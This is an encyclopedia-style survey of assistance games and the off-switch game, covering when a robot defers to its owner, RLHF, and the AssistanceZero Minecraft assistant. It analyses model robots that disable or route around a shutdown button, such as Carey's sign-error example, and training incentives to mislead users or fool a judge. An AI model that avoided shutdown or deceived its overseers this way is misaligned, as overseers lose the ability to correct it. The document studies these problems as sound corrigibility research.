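This falls below 0.25, the value of acting alone, once ε exceeds about 0.31. The robot then has a reason to disable its switch for the owner's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has little ability to judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

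The value of deferring also depends on when the owner makes mistakes. A noisily rational owner, described by the same formula as the demonstrators above, errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 2 she decides wrongly about 24 per cent of the time, and deferring to her is worth 0.34, compared with 0.29 for an owner who errs at the same rate regardless of the stakes.

For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

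Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the owner allows a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the owner's decision responds sharply to the plan's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. When the robot is certain, σ² is zero and only the second term remains, so it defers only to an owner who never makes a mistake.

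In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and noisy rationality. They objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, since game theory assumes rational players and the owner was not always rational. They instead modelled an owner who errs with probability ε as a rational player who has the true utility function with probability 1 − ε and its opposite with probability ε. Chance decides whether the robot's plan is good or bad and which kind of owner it faces, and the robot observes neither.

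The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the plan is good, the average values g of a good plan and b of a bad one (b is negative), and the probabilities r₁ and r₂ that the owner decides correctly about a good plan and a bad one. Deferring is worth

p·r₁·g + (1 − p)(1 − r₂)·b.

(The printed theorem has r₂ where it should have 1 − r₂, but its proof has the correct term.) With the numbers above and r₁ = r₂ = 1 − ε, this gives 0.45 − 0.65ε again.

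Separating r₁ from r₂ shows that a robot built this way would be most likely to stop deferring to people who say no too often. An owner who stops every bad plan is no longer worth asking once she also blocks more than 44 per cent of the good ones. But an owner who allows every good plan and misses some bad ones is always worth asking, because at worst she approves everything, which has the same result as not asking her.

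### A robot with a bug

The theorems assume that the robot may be uncertain about the owner but has no mistaken beliefs about them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that people most need an off switch when something in the robot is wrong, and that the same error may remove the robot's reason to obey.

In Carey's example, the reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The person knows θ and recommends an action. But with probability 0.1 a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In the 5 per cent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ = 1, the person loses 50. These cases contribute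 −2.5 to the expected value of the game, and the other cases cannot make up for it because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Carey then gave the person a shutdown button that works after the robot has started on the risky course, and tried several ways to make the robot respect it.

| The robot's design | Best expected value the person can get |
|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey the button | Below 0 |
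| Hard-coded to obey the button | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but able to take a route that avoids the button | Below 0 |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| Same, with a reward for shutting down equal to what it expects from continuing | Positive if avoiding the button costs it a little, below 0 if avoiding it brings a small gain |

Hard-coding works because the person can recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot ignores her. Her payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one. But a faulty robot that can avoid the button will do so, because it expects to lose a valuable outcome if she presses it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing anything useful. If the reward exactly compensates the robot for shutting down, its behavior depends on small side effects, such as whether it can use the button's parts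 for something else.

One possible reply is to let the robot check its own model. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017 that a robot should first obey for a while, test how well it predicts the person's orders, and defer permanently if it predicts them badly. Carey answered with an example in which the robot cannot distinguish two actions, one good and one bad. The robot sees the person ordering what it takes to be a single action, so it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

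Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, and which the robot would have no incentive to remove even if the rest of its design contained errors. He thought such a system could be described within the assistance-game framework. But his examples show that uncertainty about θ protects the person only against errors that the robot's designers allowed for.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

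Another objection is that even a robot that starts out uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, because the owner's answer gives it less new information. Suppose the robot has narrowed its belief about U from the range −1 to 1.5 to the range −0.1 to 0.6. The average is still 0.25, but Δ has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.007, so deferring to an owner who errs 3 per cent of the time is no longer worthwhile. Once the range excludes negative values, the robot gains nothing by deferring even to an owner who never errs.

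*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The essay's example is an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is but certain that it should make paperclips, so its uncertainty about the colour gives it no reason to let anyone stop it.

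The problem gets worse if asking takes even a little of the owner's time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), credit Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) with showing that the main results of the original game require human feedback to be free. If the time lost to a question lowers the owner's payoff by 0.01, the robot with the narrower belief will not ask it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognised a related limit in 2016. In their game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

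Carey's objection applies when a robot becomes certain of something false about what its owner wants. The usual reply, that a robot that really knows what she wants has no need to defer because it will do only what she would have approved, is correct but doesn't cover this case. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that he has a bias against admitting his true preference. The objection is therefore serious only if the robot's model can be wrong in ways the robot cannot discover, which is realistic for any complicated machine. The original argument for deferring still holds while the robot knows less than its owner about what she wants.

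A robot can also fail to learn enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can limit how confident the robot becomes in the true goal. Suppose the only efficient first step in making tea is to fill the kettle, while someone making coffee could equally well fill the kettle or grind the beans first. If the robot initially gives tea a 10 per cent chance, seeing its owner fill the kettle raises that only to 18 per cent, even if it assumes she never makes a mistake. If she does want tea, she has no other efficient first step that would raise it further. She would need a robot that expects her to choose her actions partly to communicate what she wants.

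### A robot that sees what its owner cannot

The original game assumes that the owner knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their version, the person and the AI assistant each see part of the situation but still share the same payoff.

In their main example, a person asks the assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

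| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, which is higher than under any other plan. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and she again refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The best plan therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly her goals.

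If the assistant knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't know, it can always defer without loss, which generalises the 2016 result. If the person knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't know, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Their example is a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks her. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

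One remedy is to let the assistant report what it sees. If it can report everything, always deferring is again optimal, and in the file example the average payoff rises to 2. But if it can report only part of what it sees, more communication can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

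In these examples, the person gains when the assistant bypasses her, so the assistant is not turning against her. But they do show that an assistant can serve someone's interests perfectly without leaving her in control. The best plans also require her to understand what the assistant's questions imply. If she ignores those implications, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and an assistant that could choose what she sees might do better by keeping her less informed.

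### Preferences without a common scale

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued that uncertainty is necessary but not enough. They also criticised the model by Wängberg and colleagues because real people do not try to minimise their own utility and because the robot in it never learns anyone's preferences. The robot's failure to learn is a real gap, but the first criticism matters little when there are only two options, since choosing the worse one by mistake has the same result as choosing it on purpose.

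Benavoli and colleagues had the person first send the robot her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, then acts, defers to her or does nothing. They proved that deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the robot is uncertain. If she makes mistakes, a robot that is certain never defers, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected benefit is large enough. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred, as the theory predicts. They likened this to using a standard neural network that gives no measure of its uncertainty.

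Their second argument concerns incomplete preferences. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. For example, she may find coffee in the evening better than herbal tea for taste but worse for sleep, and have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she is forced to choose, she has to settle on a rate, which may differ from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and colleagues modelled this as a random weight on each of her two utility functions. They proved that, to the robot, she then looks approximately like a person with one utility function who makes random errors, even though she is fully rational. A robot that has become certain of that one utility function will therefore stop deferring to her.

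Their remedy is to let her answer that she cannot compare the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. If the person is rational, no other action beats deferring on every utility function. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because deferring and acting can themselves be incomparable, in which case the theory does not determine which the robot should choose.

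The third part of the paper concerns explicit shutdown commands. Benavoli and colleagues require that the robot never block a shutdown that the person has ordered, never cause one that she has not ordered, and keep its preferences about the task independent of its preferences about shutdown. They prove that a utility function meeting the last condition must be the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The shutdown term must then depend on her command, for example by adding a bonus B for obeying it. B must be larger than anything the robot could gain on the task by disobeying. If disobedience can gain 5 on one task, B = 6 is enough. If it can gain 5 on each of two tasks, B = 6 is too small, and with no limit on the number of tasks, no finite B is enough. An infinite B also fails, because adding any task reward to infinity still gives infinity, so the robot could no longer tell good work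 from bad.

Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow some things to outweigh any number of others. Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic order, in which the robot first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown command and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that this order satisfies all three requirements and still lets the robot choose sensibly among tasks.

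The word "requires" in the title is too strong for this last result. A finite bonus is enough if the number of tasks has a known limit, or if the robot discounts later rewards enough to keep their total within a known limit. Strict priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because every drive risks a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the command is clear and engineers can plan for its consequences.

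They concede that their guarantees, like the 2016 guarantees, fail when the person and the machine hold different beliefs about the world, as in the game by Garber and colleagues. Their model also leaves out time, so it covers how the robot responds to a shutdown command, but not how a robot like Carey's avoids the button before anyone can press it.

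## How the model spread in alignment research, 2016 to 2026

By 2025, researchers had spent almost ten years proving theorems about assistance games and disputing the model's assumptions. The model became a familiar way to state the alignment problem, but it has had little influence on how companies train AI assistants, which they do by a different method.

### A research centre, a book and a textbook

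Russell led the academics who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, the year the first two papers on the model appeared. The Open Philanthropy Project, which advises donors, recommended a grant of about $5.6 million over five years.

Russell presented the idea to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that AI research has worked with a dangerous definition of success, in which people give a machine a fixed goal and the machine gets better and better at achieving it. He proposes three principles for the people who design machines:

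1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

In an assistance game, these become the shared reward, the hidden θ and the robot's view of the person's actions. The book goes far beyond the office supplies example, since preferences in Russell's sense cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. He also wants the machine to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person does. A robot that has ruled out iced coffee can therefore never learn that its owner wants it. A wide prior would not have prevented Carey's sign error, though, because that robot's prior included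 the right values of θ and the robot miscalculated what followed from them.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), the widely used textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, introduces students to assistance games. But Russell co-wrote the 2016 papers, directs CHAI, and wrote or co-wrote both books, so this exposure is weak evidence of what other researchers thought.

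The model's critics provide better evidence of its spread. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) counts assistance games among the four dominant approaches to alignment, but discusses them only briefly because the industry has "largely moved past them". The term "assistance games" has also broadened with use. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that he thinks of CIRL as a formalisation of one class of assistance games.

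### Baking a pie for Alice

Shah, Freire and colleagues set out the main technical argument for the model in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI before joining DeepMind, explained the argument in an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL.

The argument compares two designs for a helpful machine. A reward learner has two separate modules. One infers a probability distribution over θ, and the other acts to maximise the expected reward under that distribution. Inverse reinforcement learning fits this pattern. An assistant does both jobs in a single planner, so it can plan to learn more about θ later.

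In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, which all use the same crust. If the robot is an assistant, it makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and adds it. A reward learner cannot represent this plan, because it handles asking and baking in separate modules.

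Suppose the crust takes an hour, Alice gets home in an hour, and filling and baking the pie take another hour. The right pie is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and every hour of delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance it is the right pie | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling | 2 hours | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Ask Alice, then start baking | 3 hours | 1 | 0.73 |
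| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 2 hours | 1 | 0.81 |

A reward learner has to either guess or put off all the baking until it has asked, while the assistant puts off only the filling, which depends on the answer and is hard to take out. A robot that acted on its average reward would have no reason to delay even the filling, since each filling has the same one-in-three chance of being right and waiting only makes the pie late.

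Merging the two jobs also limits the robot to questions that matter. A new household robot might reasonably ask when Alice likes to have dinner. A module whose only task is to learn θ has just as much reason to ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because those answers are also information about θ. Only the part of the robot that makes plans can work out that aliens are unlikely to arrive, and in a reward learner that part doesn't influence the questions. An assistant can put off such a question until the answer would affect its plans.

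An assistant can learn what a person wants while helping them, as in the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues. By contrast, a reward learner would first watch someone make an entire cake, for example, and could help only with the next one.

Alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning followed by ten steps of acting, does not solve the problem. The acting module still plans as if nothing will be learned later, so it cannot plan around Alice's answer, and the learning module still has no information about which answers the plan will need. Shah and colleagues did find that the designs are equivalent when all communication has to happen before any other action, as in the two-phase games of 2016. An assistant's advantage over a reward learner comes entirely from situations in which learning and acting overlap, as they do in most of household life.

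Shah said that he and his colleagues had asked whether a machine's optimal behaviour was what people would want, and had set aside how to achieve it. Finding that behaviour means solving a POMDP, which takes far too much computation when Alice might have any of many reward functions. Shah did not plan further technical work on the mathematics, though he still thought that AI systems should reason in this integrated way. He also distinguished what a system does from how developers train it. They could in principle use human feedback to produce a system that behaves like Alice's assistant.

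### What developers did instead

Developers of language models settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe training on large amounts of text, followed by fine-tuning and RLHF, as the "dominant paradigm" for general assistants. They call assistance games "a poorly studied method" for the same purpose. Their co-authors include Russell and Anca Dragan, who wrote the 2016 papers with Hadfield-Menell.

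Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish RLHF from assistance games by the person's role. In RLHF, she gives feedback from outside, and the model learns to maximise a reward determined by her judgements. In an assistance game, she is a player who acts in the same environment as the machine and responds to what it does. The reward then depends on what she wants, regardless of what she says about the machine's work.

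Suppose a coding assistant writes a program with a bug that the user will not notice. Under RLHF, a convincing explanation can get the faulty program a high rating, so training may reward the assistant for being convincing. In an assistance game, θ might be a set of tests that the program must pass, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant then has a reason to look for the bug even if no one would have caught it.

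Assistance games and RLHF also differ in how they treat clarifying questions. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a clarifying question first reduces that value by 0.1. Answering at once is worth 0.5 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9. In an assistance game, the machine is scored on the whole conversation, so it asks. In RLHF, the conversations that people compare usually differ only in the last reply, so the reward for a question depends on how an annotator judges it against a finished answer. This is a fault in how developers usually collect comparisons, and they could have people compare whole conversations instead.

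RLHF avoids two difficulties that, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, led researchers to dismiss assistance games for complex tasks. Planning under uncertainty about θ takes a lot of computation. The assistant also needs a model of how people respond to its actions, and if that model is poor, the assistant can be useless to real people. Most earlier experiments used small grids and about ten or fewer possible values of θ, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to show that larger games are manageable by developing an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

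The paper also sketches how to train a language model this way. The moves are chat messages, and θ is a written description of a task. One language model plays the person and knows the description, and another reads the finished conversation and judges whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would no longer earn a reward for fooling the simulated person, but it still would for fooling the judge, so the proposal removes the incentive to deceive only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool.

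A former CHAI intern, who was lead author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), gives a harsher account. That paper extended the model to people who are still finding out what they like. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, he writes that formalisms of this kind "never really saw much traction". By 2022 the default was to train a reward model and optimise a neural network against it. This approach didn't include a person acting alongside the machine or model people's uncertainty about their own preferences. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

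His explanation for the lack of practical use fits what Laidlaw and colleagues found. Another obstacle would remain even if the algorithms were faster. An engineer who writes a planner by hand can build uncertainty about θ into it, but training a large neural network is a search for any program that scores well, and the program it finds may keep no such uncertainty.

His verdict on the theory is more open to doubt, since work such as the partially observable off-switch game has kept producing results that nobody expected in 2016. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

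Even researchers who apply game theory to alignment often use a model other than the assistance game. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes as its basic case a contest between two policies for a language model. The payoffs depend on which policy's answers people prefer, but the people are not players. The survey treats cooperative games with a shared objective as one of several extensions.

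### People without a utility function

An assistance game depends on there being a θ to learn. Spizzirri denies that there is one, relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, people's preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can describe everything a person values. The robot's uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because the robot can assign probabilities to many utility functions but can't represent the possibility that the person doesn't have one.

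Spizzirri also invokes David Hume's point that facts alone never establish what ought to be. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and the robot sees the same choice each time. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to learn what is right, but a less serious one for a machine meant to help its owner get what she wants, because what she wants is a fact about her. The robot still has to distinguish her convictions from her mistakes.

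Spizzirri also objects that a powerful machine changes the world in which it learned people's values, and that those values may then no longer fit. The standard game handles such changes badly because it assumes θ is fixed. For the noisily rational tea or coffee drinker with β = 2, each morning that she reaches for the coffee press multiplies the odds that she is a coffee drinker by about 7.4, and each morning that she reaches for the kettle divides them by the same amount. If she drinks coffee for a hundred mornings and then switches to tea for good, the robot needs a hundred mornings of tea to get back to even odds. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, Mayer's 2024 MIT thesis, studies the case in which the goal can change.

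A defender can accept much of this and relax the assumptions one at a time. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* drops the assumption that the person knows θ. Someone who has never eaten durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, has to try it to find out, and a robot that assumes she knows her own tastes will take her first purchase as evidence that she likes it. In simulations with four kinds of imperfect learner, a robot with the correct model of how the person learns helped all four, but one that ignored the learning could leave the person worse off than no robot. Modeling the learning makes inference harder, because the robot has to keep a probability distribution over what the person currently believes about her own preferences.

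Benavoli and colleagues relaxed the assumption of a single utility function by letting the person say that she cannot compare two options. Spizzirri replied to proposals of this kind that the machine must eventually act, whether by applying a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person, and that asking does not scale. Asking is practical for a household robot that needs to know whether its owner would rather have coffee or sleep, but not for a system that moderates millions of posts and would need someone to weigh free expression against safety each time.

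Some approaches do without utility functions. The contests in the survey by Cai and colleagues need only pairwise preferences, which can form a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. No scoring of the answers agrees with all three majorities, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that a slightly wrong reward function can make an assistant harmful, and instead has its assistant increase the person's empowerment, her ability to influence what happens next. Such a robot might clear the counter and put the kettle and coffee press within reach, but it would have no reason to make the coffee.

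The simplest reply is that θ need not describe a whole person. Laidlaw and colleagues allow it to be any information that specifies the shared task, such as the tests a program should pass or the house a player wants to build. Someone with no fixed rule for trading off liberty against equality can still want a particular house. Spizzirri concedes that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside supervision, so the two sides hardly disagree about such tools. But restricting θ to a task leaves out a large part of what Russell proposed. His first principle concerns everything people care about, for as long as they will care about it, and the objection still applies to that broader aim.

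## Computing what the assistant should do, 2018 to 2026

Even if θ describes only a house that someone wants to build, a computer still has to work out what the assistant should do. The POMDP reduction of 2016 gives a correct procedure for this, but it was practical only for tiny problems. Several of the shortcuts that researchers have found since then rely on the person already knowing θ.

### Why planning over beliefs is hard

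In an MDP, a plan assigns one action to each state. A robot that is unsure of θ needs a conditional plan, such as "fetch the milk now; if she then fills the kettle, fetch the tea, and if she grinds the beans, fetch a filter". Suppose the robot acts three times, has four possible actions, and sees one of four human actions after each of its first two moves. Its plan must cover 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, so there are 4²¹, or about 4 trillion, possible plans.

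The best plan depends on the robot's belief. A plan has one value if the owner wants tea and another if she wants coffee, so an uncertain robot has to average the two values, weighted by how likely it thinks each preference is. Exact algorithms build plans backwards from the last step and discard those that are not best under any belief, but the number of remaining plans can still multiply at every step.

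The coordinator in an assistance game must search even more plans, because it also chooses a decision rule for the person. If θ has two possible values, there are 64 combinations of action and decision rule at each step, and the same three-step problem has about 10³⁸ plans.

### Leaving the person's choice to the person

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues took the decision rules out of the search in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A planner that works backwards already knows how the robot will respond to anything the person does next. The person knows θ, so for each θ the planner can calculate which action would serve her best and ignore the others. Let σ be a plan that starts with some robot action and continues with the plan σ(aᴴ) if the person takes action aᴴ. Its value to someone with parameter θ is

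V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of E[V(σ(aᴴ), s′, θ)],

where s′ is the next state. The maximum replaces the decision rule. With four human actions and ten values of θ, the planner evaluates 40 cases in each state, whereas the coordinator would have more than a million decision rules to try. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal.

In a simulated cooking game with two ingredients, the older method took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and with four it used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. The new method took 0.07 seconds with two recipes, 0.11 with three and 0.31 with six. The same idea also improved approximate algorithms, which handled a version of the game with about 10 billion states.

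The older method finds the robot's best policy only when the person is perfectly rational. Replacing the maximum with an average over noisy choices lets the robot plan for someone who makes mistakes, as long as her choices still depend on how well each action would turn out.

### Signals that only work between partners

With a faster solver, Malik and colleagues could study optimal behaviour in games too large to solve by hand. In one, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both recipes need bread and meat. A person who ignores the robot's need to learn starts on any useful ingredient, often one that the recipes share. A person who plays optimally prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started on the tomatoes if she wanted soup. In these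 tests, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while a pair using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

Researchers call this pragmatic-pedagogic play. The person is pedagogic because she chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the robot is pragmatic because it interprets her actions as deliberate signals. Fisac and colleagues had developed a method for it in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). According to Malik and colleagues, that method worked only for noisily rational people, approximated the range of possible beliefs with a finite set, and did not guarantee an optimal result.

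The calculation is circular, since the person's best signal depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which signals she would send. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, let the signals develop through practice instead of calculating them. They trained two neural networks together on a 5 × 5 grid containing two kinds of object. One network stood in for the person and was given the kind to collect. The other, the assistant, had to infer this from the first network's movements. The pair gained a point for each correct object and lost a point for each wrong one.

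When the researchers deducted 0.4 points from the pair's score for every move by the informed network, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for the informed network alone. The assistant collected most of the points, and it had learned to draw conclusions when its partner stayed still. In another small game, it learned to get information from its partner by moving to where the partner could see it. The partner then stepped closer to the object only if the object was one to collect.

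Ten people then took the informed network's place, in a version with lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the two networks together had scored 4.6. In 12 per cent of the games, the assistant inferred the wrong fruit and collected only that. In the other games, people did as well with the assistant as the network had. Woodward and colleagues blamed the errors on the assistant having adapted too closely to one partner. In another of their experiments, each pair of networks always began by moving in the same direction, but the direction varied from one training run to the next, so the convention would be useless to a human newcomer.

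### A house the assistant cannot see

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a far larger game in 2025. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a player sees the blueprint of a house as a transparent overlay and builds the house with an assistant that cannot see the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Either player can move, place a block or break one, for a total of more than 20,000 possible actions, although few are available at any moment. The blueprints come from houses that people had built in Minecraft for an earlier project, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

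Here θ is the whole blueprint, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. But houses resemble one another, so the assistant can infer a lot from a few blocks. It can also give some help while knowing few of the details. For example, it can dig out the foundation as soon as the player has marked its outline, but it has to know much more to add the decorations.

The reward measures progress. Let d(s, θ) be the edit distance, which is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current world into the finished house. Each step earns

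R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

so a correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would pay the players for damaging the house, but the accompanying text gives the values correctly.) The textbook vacuum robot that dumps dirt to clean it up again would gain nothing here, because breaking a correct block costs exactly what replacing it earns.

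Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human player and looked for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for an optimal pair of policies. Finding that response means solving a POMDP for the assistant alone.

### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that tries actions and gradually makes the successful ones more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house from a blueprint it could see. When the blueprint was hidden, a version of PPO with a memory of past events learned to build nothing.

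Placing a block raises the expected reward only if the assistant is more than 50 per cent sure that the block is correct. At 40 per cent, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. An untrained assistant is almost always wrong, so its early attempts mainly teach it that touching blocks loses points. It stops touching them before it has learned enough about houses to make good guesses. The reward is also a very noisy signal, because it depends on the human player's actions too and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO fails because it has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from this one signal.

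Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, along with other adjustments, raised its contribution to 7 per cent of the house. But with this reward the problem is no longer an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the change could be dangerous. An assistant that gets no reward for the player's blocks has a reason to stop her from placing them so that it can place them itself.

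### Searching with a predicted blueprint

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by tree search, simulating many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. This search requires the outcome of each move and the value of that outcome. Neither is available to an assistant, because the next state depends on what the player does and the reward depends on the blueprint, which the assistant can't see.

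AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs. As in AlphaZero, one suggests actions and another estimates the total reward still to come. The third predicts the blueprint, as a probability for each type of block in each cell, and the fourth predicts the player's next action. Each simulated step of the search then works as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that the network suggests or that have done well in earlier simulations.
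2. It draws an action for the player from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state and calculates the expected reward from the predicted blueprint.
4. When it reaches a new situation, the network makes fresh predictions from everything that has happened so far, including the simulated actions.

The last step lets the assistant plan around what it expects to learn, which the reward learner in Shah's pie example could not do. Predicting cell by cell also avoids listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The network outputs 11,000 probabilities, which are enough to calculate a step's expected reward because the edit distance is a sum over cells.

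The network trains on games the assistant plays with the simulated player. The true blueprint is known during training, so the network can learn to predict it directly instead of inferring it from rewards. An extra term in the training objective keeps the predictions from drifting towards the most recent houses. In a smaller test, removing this term cut the assistant's share of the building from 25 to 18 per cent.

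The main comparison covered 1,000 games on houses that the assistants had never seen, with a simulated player that imitated human players:

| Assistant | Goal completed by the pair | Player's place and break actions | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

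With AssistanceZero, the player and assistant finished more of the house, and the player did 21 per cent less work. Switching off the search after training didn't change the results, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

### Choosing the simulated player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players as training partners for the assistant. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant, and checked how well each simulation predicted these people's actions and matched their speed. Four of the eight show the pattern:

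| Simulated player | Prediction error (cross entropy) | Goal completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational (trained by PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
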